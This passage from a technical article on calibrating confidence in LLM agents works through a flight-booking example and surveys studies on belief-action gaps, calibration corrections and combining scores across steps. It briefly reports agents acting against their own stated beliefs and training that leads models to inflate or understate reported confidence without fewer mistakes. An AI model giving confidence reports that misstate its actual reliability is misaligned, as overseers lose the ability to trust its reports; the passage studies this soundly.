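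The labels themselves were less impressive. Their Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, but a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25 on the usual scale for true-or-false claims. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% as the agent gathered evidence. That makes sense in a game where objects generally stay put until the player moves them, but in a booking system the agent would have to become less confident in a "confirmed" claim about seats as time passed.

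### When stated beliefs and actions diverge

An explicit belief helps only if the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues list Agent-BRACE as a method that treats a mismatch between belief and action as a warning sign, but Agent-BRACE's main results concern task success and calibration. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this mismatch directly in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely a condition was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

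If the stated probability contains all the model's information about a case, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has the condition. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test, even after recalibration, so the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out.

The size of the gap varied. Yamin and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the condition from the model's stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second input. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The improvement was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. Decisions also mostly moved in the expected direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

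This suggests that when the flight agent decides to reread the seat data, it may be less certain than its stated confidence indicates. A builder can check this by logging the stated confidence, the decision and the result of the new reading.

Agents also act despite doubts they have stated. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents wrote down which answers were still possible at each turn. When several were possible, untrained agents still committed to one on 3.2% to 69.1% of turns, depending on the setting. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 10.0%. However, the trained agents followed their written beliefs so closely that errors in those beliefs became wrong answers.

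*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a small grid world where the model could see the whole map. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, and inferred from its past moves which positions it preferred. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason before moving reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved towards it anyway. The gap is a rough measure because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning.

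A low environment score should block the action until the agent has read the data again. As with reliability labels on search results, adding the score to the model's context isn't enough.

### Planning around explicit assumptions

An agent can use its assumptions to choose a plan, instead of waiting until the last step. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCE, a system for simulated household agents that work together. A language model first reasons about the available actions. PCE then extracts the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the food is in the living room", and arranges them in a decision tree. Each branch treats an assumption as true or false, and each path ends in an action.

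A language model estimates how likely a path's assumptions $S$ are, $L(S)$, and how much the action $a$ would help if they hold, $G(a)$. The score subtracts the effort $C(a)$ of moving or sending a message, weighted by $\lambda_c$:

$$U(S, a) = L(S)\,G(a) - \lambda_c\, C(a).$$

PCE achieved higher success rates and efficiency than methods that rely on frequent messages between agents, on two benchmarks and with three models.

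The formula would need a change before it could manage bookings, because it gives an action no gain when its assumption is false but doesn't subtract any harm. Suppose the path "a seat is free, so change the booking" has a likelihood of 0.72, a gain of 1 and negligible effort, so it scores 0.72. The path "no seat is free, so read the seat data again" can score at most 0.28, so the agent would change the booking without checking. Leaving out harm is reasonable when a wrong guess means walking to an empty cupboard, but it is a poor fit for a change that the customer can't reverse.

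*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes between planning all the way to the goal on unverified assumptions and planning only as far as observed facts support. The flight agent could take the second approach by comparing fares and choosing a flight, then rereading the seat data before planning the change.

### Reading again and conditional writes

Before an action that can't be undone, the agent should reread whatever the action depends on, even if the estimate is high, because a mistake would do more harm. At 0.5 changes an hour, a two-second-old reading is still correct with probability 0.9997. Another customer can still take the seat in the short gap between rereading and acting.

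A conditional write closes that gap. The agent reads the booking and receives its version number, say 17. It then submits its change on the condition that the version is still 17. The booking system checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody else can alter the record in between. If the version is now 18, the write fails, and the agent reads the booking again and reconsiders the change.

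With such a condition, the agent no longer needs to estimate whether the booking has changed, because an attempt based on an outdated reading fails instead of making a wrong change. But the booking's version number doesn't show whether the fee has risen or the flight is full, so each assumption needs its own safeguard.

| Assumption | Safeguard in the booking system |
|---|---|
| The booking is unchanged | The change requires the version number that the agent read |
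| A seat is free | The change fails if the flight is full, and the customer keeps the old seat |
| The fee is €45 | The change includes a maximum fee |
| The last attempt did or didn't go through | Each request has an identifier, so the system ignores a repeat |
| This is the live system | None, because a test copy accepts the same call |

The second safeguard works only if the system swaps the old seat for the new one in a single operation. If the agent has to cancel the old booking first, the customer can end up with neither seat.

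Estimates are still useful for actions that can't be made conditional, such as sending an email or making a phone call. They also help earlier in the run, when the agent must decide whether a list is recent enough to be worth comparing.

### Memory that goes stale

Old readings are harder to recognise when the agent keeps them between conversations. Lin and colleagues note that a memory entry can become outdated while remaining relevant, so a search for relevant entries will still return it. An agent can also store a guess and later treat it as a fact. *Belief Memory* (2026) similarly criticises existing memory systems for turning partial evidence into firm conclusions and dropping the uncertainty.

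A guess saved in one conversation can look like a fact in the next. If the flight agent stores "the customer wants to move the 9 October flight" when its task confidence is 0.55, but doesn't store the score, an agent that opens the account the next day can't tell that this was a guess. Each entry should therefore include its source, the time of the reading and the confidence at that time.

Different entries also need different rates. If customers change their home airport at a rate of 0.1 a year, a year-old entry still holds with probability 0.90, whereas a seat count is useless after a day. Little research addresses this directly. Lin and colleagues labelled 31 of the 120 papers in their survey as concerning memory, but only 4 of those had memory as their only stage label. *EvoArena* (2026) tests memory while workflows, code repositories and user preferences change.

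### Benchmarks that change during the task

Many agent benchmarks can't reveal stale assumptions, because their state changes only when the agent acts. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) describes WebArena, SWE-bench and OSWorld as static, and tests agents as tool servers change between versions. Benchmarks labeled "dynamic" may not test assumptions about the outside world either. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* classes τ²-bench as dynamic because simulated users change and correct their requests, but this mainly tests task confidence.

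Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to the problem of the lost seat:

- *STT-Arena* (2026) changes the state abruptly at any step, using triggers based on time, location or both, so that the agent's original plan no longer works.
- *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the rules without announcing it. One relevant factor gives way to another, and a further factor starts to have the opposite effect.
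- *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) combines changing conditions with noisy observations and an incomplete view of the state.

These benchmarks test whether an agent adapts after a change, not whether its environment confidence was calibrated beforehand. A builder can study that calibration in a copy of the booking system by selling the last seat at varying times after the agent has read the seat data.

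## Checking and correcting the reported numbers

Each of the four scores is meant to be a probability, so a builder can check it against cases with known outcomes. For each score, the builder compares the stated confidence with the share of cases that were right, fits a correction and tests it on fresh cases. Each score needs its own correction because some scores may be too low and others too high. For example, the decay formula may give too little confidence to seat data on quiet routes while the same agent is far too confident about its change fees.

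### Labels for the four scores

A label records whether a case was right in the sense that the score refers to.

| Score | The case counts as right if | Source of the label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The fee or call is correct for the Friday the agent chose and the data it received | Recalculation by code or by someone with the fare rules | Moderate |
| Task | The customer wanted what the agent set out to do | The customer | High |
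| Tool | The return was accurate and complete at that moment | An independent record | Moderate for single facts, high for completeness |
| Environment | The assumption still held when the agent acted | A second reading just before the action | Low |

If the agent calculates a €45 fee correctly from a faulty fare table, the case counts as correct for the output score and incorrect for the tool score. A single label for whether the customer got the right result can't calibrate any of the four scores, because it would count the fee as an error whenever the customer meant the other Friday.

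Complaints are a poor source of task labels, because customers who get a tolerable flight on the wrong day may say nothing. Better labels come from asking a random sample of customers to confirm how the agent read their request, including when task confidence is high. The labels in Matsnev's modified benchmarks show whether an agent notices a missing detail, but not whether it guesses that detail correctly, so they can't show whether 0.55 is the correct confidence for the nearer Friday. Matsnev also notes that the gaps were artificial and recommends tasks with natural ambiguity.

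A second language model can label outputs at scale, but its mistakes distort the results. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked subset. If a judge reverses one label in ten at random, outputs with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 will appear correct only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, and the builder will lower a score that was already accurate.

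The labelled cases must also include work that the router would let through. If people check only low-confidence cases, the builder won't learn how often high-confidence work is wrong, and those are the errors that go through unchecked. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any policy that acts on the score while collecting data, or adjusting for the selection afterwards.

### A worked reliability table

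A reliability table groups cases by stated confidence and shows how many in each group were right. For example, an agent might state a confidence of 0.9 for 50 fee calculations and 0.6 for another 50.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The last column also shows the direction of the error, which ECE discards. This agent is overconfident when it reports 0.9 and calibrated when it reports 0.6.

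The obvious correction replaces 0.9 with 0.70 and keeps 0.60. On these cases the ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.55, barely above chance. At a threshold of 0.75, the router let 50 calculations through with the original scores, 15 of them wrong. With the corrected scores, it would send all 100 to verification, which is safer, but the scores would no longer help choose which fees to check. Giving every case a confidence of 0.65 would produce a Brier score of 0.228, almost as good as the corrected scores' 0.225.

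Even the remaining difference between the groups could be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cases the agent got right runs from about 0.56 to 0.81 in the upper group and from 0.46 to 0.72 in the lower one. The data show that 0.9 is too high, but not that the agent is right more often when it reports 0.9 than when it reports 0.6. The builder would need about 320 cases in the upper group alone to estimate a share near 0.70 to within 0.05.

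Small groups also inflate the ECE. With ten groups of ten cases and accuracies around 70%, even a perfectly calibrated score has an expected ECE of about 0.11. A builder with 100 labels should use a few large groups and report how many cases each contains.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Most scores take more than two values, so a correction has to be a function that covers all of them. Two common methods work on the log-odds of the confidence, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and convert the result back to a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

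$$c_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma(z/T), \qquad c_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b).$$

Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$. A value above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes them all away from it. Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and a shift $b$, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together. Both methods need a small adjustment to confidences of exactly 0% or 100%, such as replacing 100% with 99%, because the log-odds are otherwise infinite.

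Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and fits the best set of steps that never go down, without assuming a particular curve. If a group with higher confidence has a lower share of correct cases than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling ($T = 2.44$) | Platt scaling ($a = 0.25$, $b = 0.31$) | Isotonic regression |
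|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling corrects the upper group but makes the lower group, which was already accurate, worse, because it can only pull both towards 0.5. Platt scaling fits this table exactly because it has two parameters and the table has two groups. If the 0.92 for the change fee in the flight example were an uncorrected score from this agent, Platt scaling would lower it to 0.71, and the router would have the fee recalculated. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three, but with few labels its steps can fit noise.

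None of these methods can add discrimination. They use only the score, so two fees with a stated confidence of 0.9 receive the same corrected value even if one is right and the other wrong. They also usually keep the cases in the same order, which leaves AUROC unchanged because it depends only on the order. There are two exceptions. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties, and Platt scaling reverses the order if the fitted slope is negative. That reversal would be useful only for a score that ranks wrong cases above right ones.

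Zhang, Xiong and Wu's results follow this pattern. Their agents ran on six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities cut ECE from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610. To improve the ranking, they had to add information, so they described each run with 48 features, such as how the token probabilities changed between steps, and used logistic regression to turn these into a confidence score. A version that selected the most useful features reached an AUROC of 0.706 and an ECE of 0.102 on GPQA.

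### Testing on fresh cases

A correction tends to look good on the cases used to fit it, so the builder has to test it on others. Steps from the same run share an outcome, so they must all go in either the fitting data or the test data. If the builder fits the correction on steps 1 to 5 of a run and tests it on step 6, the test reuses an outcome from the fitting data. Repeated attempts at one task must also stay together.

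Lin and colleagues measured how many labels a correction needs, using Qwen2.5-32B and a set of 300 question-answering runs. With 25 labelled runs, isotonic regression improved calibration in about three quarters of the random splits, and with 200 it almost always did. AUROC never rose above that of the original score, however many labels they used. The uncertainty in these results roughly doubled when they refitted the correction in every resample, so an interval that treats the fitted correction as fixed is too narrow.

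If the score has a low ECE but an AUROC near 0.5 on the fresh cases, more labels won't help. The builder needs a different score or more inputs, such as the length of the run.

### How far stated confidence is off

Matsnev's tests provide the clearest evidence that agents are overconfident. Across 15 combinations of prompting method and benchmark, GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and the confidence it stated at the last step was higher than its success rate in every combination. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp was also overconfident in all of them. Matsnev concludes that these confidence scores can help to rank runs but can't be used as probabilities without a correction.

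These gaps also reflect how hard the tasks were. GPT-5.1 completed only 14–25% of the modified shopping tasks, so a typical stated confidence of 0.8 would have been about 0.6 too high. If an agent always reports 0.8, its ECE rises from small on easy tasks to very large on hard ones.

Newer models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 in answers they had based on evidence. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. When the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 98.4, and 81.4% were right. Only five answers got a lower confidence, and one of those was right. Scores below 90 may be a useful warning, but they are rare, and a correction would change nearly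 all the higher scores to about 82. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of its question types. It was still the best calibrated model, with a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but not always with newer models. A temperature fitted to an overconfident model would make Opus 4.6's calibration worse, because it would pull scores that are already too cautious closer to 0.5.

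A model can also forecast whether it will succeed before it starts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit excluded 13 of them, and the model attempted the rest. Its forecasts tended to rank the conjectures it settled above the others (AUROC 0.714). This ranking can help decide which problems to try first, but AUROC doesn't measure whether forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time.

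### Confidence at checkpoints during a run

An agent can be well calibrated at the start of a long run and badly calibrated by the end. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. This forecast covers doubts about the output, task, tools and environment together, and it can be checked against the final outcome alone. It must be tested separately, because calibrated confidence in single steps doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run.

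Their measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), treats every step as a separate forecast of the final outcome. Let $r_{jt}$ be the forecast at step $t$ of run $j$, and let $Y_j$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. With $n$ forecasts in total, sorted into groups $I_m$ of similar confidence,

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|I_m|}{n}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m}\bigl(Y_j - r_{jt}\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

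Two models answered questions from HotpotQA in up to six steps, and two others did household tasks in ALFWorld in up to 50 steps. The table gives the forecast minus the outcome early and late in the run, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
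| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, and each had a higher gap late than early. Gemini's late gap rests on only 13 forecasts, so its size is uncertain. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going at step 45 will fail, but the agents' forecasts don't fall to match. A single TC-ECE hides this drift because it pools all the steps, and early underconfidence can partly cancel late overconfidence. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at different points in the run.

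They also compared the stated forecasts with a baseline logistic regression that uses only the step number. It learns from labelled runs how often a run succeeds after reaching a given step. The middle row shows the stated forecasts after correction with isotonic regression, which gives them a similar advantage.

| Forecast | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA: TC-ECE | AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld: TC-ECE | AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld: TC-ECE | AUROC |
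|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated, corrected | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 | < 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number ranked the runs far better than either model's stated forecast. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecast had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast clearly ranked the runs better than the step number, whose AUROC was 0.495, but the forecast's TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher. Stated confidence therefore didn't consistently beat the step-number baseline. The step number is much less useful for predicting outcomes on HotpotQA, where most runs take about three steps, than on ALFWorld, where they can last for 50.

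Llama's corrected forecasts have a near-zero TC-ECE, but they are a real example of the constant score that is calibrated but uninformative. The original forecasts tended to rank failures above successes. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it gave nearly every step the same forecast of about 0.11, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. Reversing the original ranking would give an AUROC of about 0.71, which is still lower than the AUROC of the step number.

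Correcting all the steps together also left much of the drift. On HotpotQA, isotonic regression cut Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gaps at late steps hardly changed. A builder can fit separate corrections for early and late steps, or use the step number as a second input to the correction. Adding the step number can also improve the ranking, since it may supply information that the stated forecast lacks.

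The two ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action, but this confidence was too low. Lin and colleagues counted an action as right if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. Qwen3.5-9B's action confidence was too low at all 50 steps, by an average of 0.225 early in the run and 0.311 late, even though its forecast for the whole run was too high by the end. A correction fitted to one of these numbers would therefore make the other worse. Underconfidence also didn't help the agent spot its mistakes. Its mean confidence at the first wrong action was still 0.86.

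The evidence on long runs comes from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so it may not apply to frontier agents. However, Matsnev found a related problem with GPT-5.1. On ALFWorld, multiplying the model's step confidences together predicted success with an AUROC of 0.909 for one prompting method. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.916, because failed runs were longer and multiplying gives longer runs lower scores.

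### When the agent or the task changes

Companies replace the model behind an agent every few months, and a correction fitted to the old model may not suit the new one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this for a separate predictor that reads an agent's run and forecasts the outcome. The study used 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Cao fitted the predictor and its Platt scaling to runs from nine models, then applied them to runs from the tenth. The predictor committed to a forecast as soon as its confidence in success or failure reached 0.95.

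Across all ten models, the predictor's forecasts of success had a mean confidence of 0.966, and 94.6% were right. Its forecasts of failure had a mean confidence of 0.961, but only 85.4% were right. Its forecasts of success were much less accurate for gpt-5-mini, where only 78% were right.

Part of such an error comes from a change in the success rate. If a new agent succeeds more often than the old ones, the same evidence should lead to a higher confidence. When nothing else changes, the builder can multiply the odds of each score by

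$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})},$$

where $\pi$ is the success rate. For example, if it rises from 80% to 90%, the factor is 9/4, and a score of 0.70 becomes 0.84. The adjustment assumes that the scores of right cases, and those of wrong cases, are distributed as before.

Cao applied this adjustment using the new agents' true success rates, which a builder wouldn't know before deployment. It reduced the average error in failure predictions from 0.106 to 0.042, but two errors persisted. Cao also trained a predictor on eight models and tested it on the remaining two, for all 45 possible pairs. Its confidence that gpt-5-mini would succeed was still too high by a median of 0.138, and its confidence that claude-opus-4.6 would fail was too high by a median of 0.111. Both remained overestimates whichever other model was left out. For a typical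 pair, though, the two models' calibration errors differed by only 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, below the 0.05 threshold Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem.

Cao then looked for the two errors on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast success for gpt-5-mini, so Cao couldn't measure that error. For claude-opus-4.6, the predictor made 45 failure predictions with a gap of 0.062, but the interval was −0.109 to 0.256, which includes zero. Cao therefore found no general failure of transfer, but did find that a predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be off by more than 0.1 for a particular agent, so a small average error across earlier agents isn't enough reason to trust a threshold on the next one.

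Changing the task can do more damage. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained their feature-based correction on one set of questions and applied it to others.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if trained on the target | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
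| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The correction transferred well from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, both of which test factual knowledge, but badly to GPQA. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, it ranked the answers as well as a correction trained on HLE, but its confidence was off by 0.5 on average, probably because the agents rarely got HLE questions right. Here the builder can keep the score and refit only the last step, which needs far fewer labels than starting again.

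Training on a wider mix of tasks helps with calibration. A version trained on seven question sets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need planning and tools, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained on GAIA itself. However, its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

The same caution applies when a company replaces a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The smaller model fails in situations the large one could handle, so a correction fitted to the large model will tend to be too optimistic for the smaller one. Lin and colleagues found no study that measured this for complete agent runs.

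### Why models are overconfident, and training that helps

One cause is that models learn to state confidence from text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. People seldom write "I'm 55% sure", and those who do rarely report later whether they were right.

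Reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the training never corrects an inflated number. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues report a similar 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but tuning on human preferences could make their self-assessments less reliable and more overconfident.

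Agents can be overconfident for other reasons too. Matsnev suggests that a model tends to justify an action it has already chosen, and cites Oh and colleagues' observation that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the transcript grows. Matsnev's tests asked for confidence after the action. Asking for it beforehand might help, but the tests didn't compare the two orders.

Training can correct overconfidence if the reward depends on the stated confidence in the right way. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is an example. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

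$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

The expected penalty has derivative $2(q-p)$ with respect to $q$, so it is smallest at $q = p$. Some penalties for confident mistakes lack this property. If a right answer earns $q$ and a wrong one loses $q$, the expected reward is $q(2p-1)$, which is highest at a stated confidence of 1 whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

The reward that Xuan and colleagues used for search agents is proper only if its two constants are equal. Otherwise, the best confidence to state is

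$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}.$$

If the constant for wrong answers is twice the one for right answers, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting a confidence of 0.54. A builder might want that caution, but should then treat the number as a score that needs correcting, not as a probability.

Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the model hardly ever varies its confidence. Reinforcement learning compares the outputs a model produces, so a model that reports 95% nearly every time gets few chances to learn that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and adds a training stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns from confidence targets based on its own sampled attempts, which spreads its reported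 confidence over a wider range. Across 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination in open-weight models with several reinforcement learning methods. Training can improve discrimination, which correcting finished scores cannot do, because it can teach the model to give different numbers to cases it previously treated alike.

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* proposes a similar target for forecasts made before answering. The model outputs its estimated chance of success, and a proper scoring rule compares that number with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. For example, a model that gets a question right in six of ten attempts should output 0.6.

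These methods need access to the model's weights, so a builder who uses a closed model can only correct its scores from outside. They also change what the score responds to. Lin and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for low uncertainty may learn to report less uncertainty without making fewer mistakes. A builder who trains a model on its confidence should therefore make a new reliability table from tasks left out of the training, and refit the correction.

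## Combining the scores across dimensions and steps

Once a builder has corrected the four scores, each is roughly a probability, and they can be combined into a single number. That number can be used to rank runs for a report or to estimate how likely the whole action is to be right. How to calculate it depends on how the uncertainties are related, both among the four scores for one action and across the steps of a run.

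### Merging the four scores for one action

In the flight example, task confidence is 0.55, tool confidence 0.90, environment confidence 0.72 and output confidence 0.92. Three simple rules for combining these scores give very different totals.

| Rule | Total | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | A high score can make up for a low one |
| Minimum | 0.55 | Whenever the most doubtful condition holds, the other three hold too |
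| Product | 0.33 | The four conditions hold or fail independently |

The mean of the four scores is too high an estimate of the probability that all four conditions hold, because a correct fee doesn't make up for the wrong Friday. That probability can be at most the lowest of the four scores. It is smallest if no two faults ever occur together. The chances of a fault then add up to 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.91, which leaves a probability of 0.09 that all four conditions hold.

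The product lies between these limits, and moderate dependence changes the total only slightly. On a busy Friday, for example, the fare tool is more likely to cut off its list, and seats also sell faster. Suppose half of all Fridays are busy, with a tool confidence of 0.82 and an environment confidence of 0.54, and the other half are quiet, with 0.98 and 0.90. The averages are still 0.90 and 0.72, and the total rises only from 0.328 to 0.335.

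In this case the router's decision doesn't depend on how the doubts are related, because every possible combined score is below its threshold of 0.75. The choice of rule matters more when no single score is alarming. If all four scores were 0.80, the mean and the minimum would also be 0.80, and the agent would go ahead. If the doubts were independent, the action would be right only 41% of the time. The product has a different drawback because it falls whenever a builder adds another score. Four scores have to average about 0.93 before their product reaches 0.75, so a threshold chosen for one score doesn't suit a product of four.

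Whichever rule the system uses, it should store the four scores alongside the total. If the customer confirms 9 October, the system can replace 0.55 with a value close to 1, and the product rises to 0.60. A new seat reading then raises it to 0.83. The system couldn't calculate either update if it had stored only the total of 0.33. Lin and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues, in which each component reports a full probability distribution. The system combines these distributions instead of comparing numbers with different meanings to a threshold. Lin and colleagues found no agent system in their survey that works this way.

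### From single steps to a whole run

A long run can be unreliable even when each step is very reliable. If a run has 50 independent steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole run succeeds with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. To reach 0.90, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Small errors in the scores also compound. If an agent reports 0.995 at every step when the true probability is 0.99, its scores imply a 0.78 probability that the run succeeds, instead of 0.61.

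This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the run. That is often wrong for agents that can recover, for example by repeating a query that timed out, and the product is then too low. It also assumes that the steps are independent. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

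Here $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, both standard deviations are 0.3, and the formula gives 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The positive correlation makes success more likely because the errors cluster in the same runs. In 1,000 runs, each step fails 100 times. If the steps are independent, about 10 runs contain both errors, so 190 runs fail. With a correlation of 0.5, 55 runs contain both errors, so 145 fail.

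Clustering is most extreme when a single doubt affects every step. Suppose the flight agent takes 12 steps and a builder multiplies in the task confidence of 0.55 at each one. The total falls below 0.001, but the probability that the Friday is right throughout is still 0.55, because it is the same Friday at every step. The builder should count that doubt once for the whole run. Doubt about a fare list that five later steps rely on should also count once, and the age of the seat data matters only when the agent acts on them. Only output confidence can reasonably count at every step, because each step can add a new mistake.

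### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

Calibrating the score at each step doesn't solve the problem of dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the two scores gives 0.25.

| How the coin decides the steps | Product of confidences | True success rate of the run |
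|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed on heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Step 1 succeeds on heads, step 2 on tails | 0.25 | 0 |

The same calibrated scores give a total that is too low in one case and too high in the other. For longer runs, knowing the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough either. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed or fail on a separate fair coin flip, and step 3 succeeds whenever those two steps have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is independent, yet all three succeed with probability 0.25, twice the 0.125 that comes from multiplying their individual probabilities.

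Multiplication does give the right answer if each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. With $Y_t = 1$ when step $t$ is right, and a run that succeeds only if all $T$ steps are right,

$$\Pr(\text{run succeeds}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1 \text{ were right}).$$

An agent's stated confidences don't generally have this meaning, because the agent may not know about an earlier mistake. The product would also be exact if a step counted as right only when the run could still succeed after it. Under that definition, step 1 in the second row of the table is always wrong, so its confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. But nobody can observe in the middle of a run whether success is still possible, and estimating that is as hard as the original problem.

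### Overconfidence and dependence pull in opposite directions

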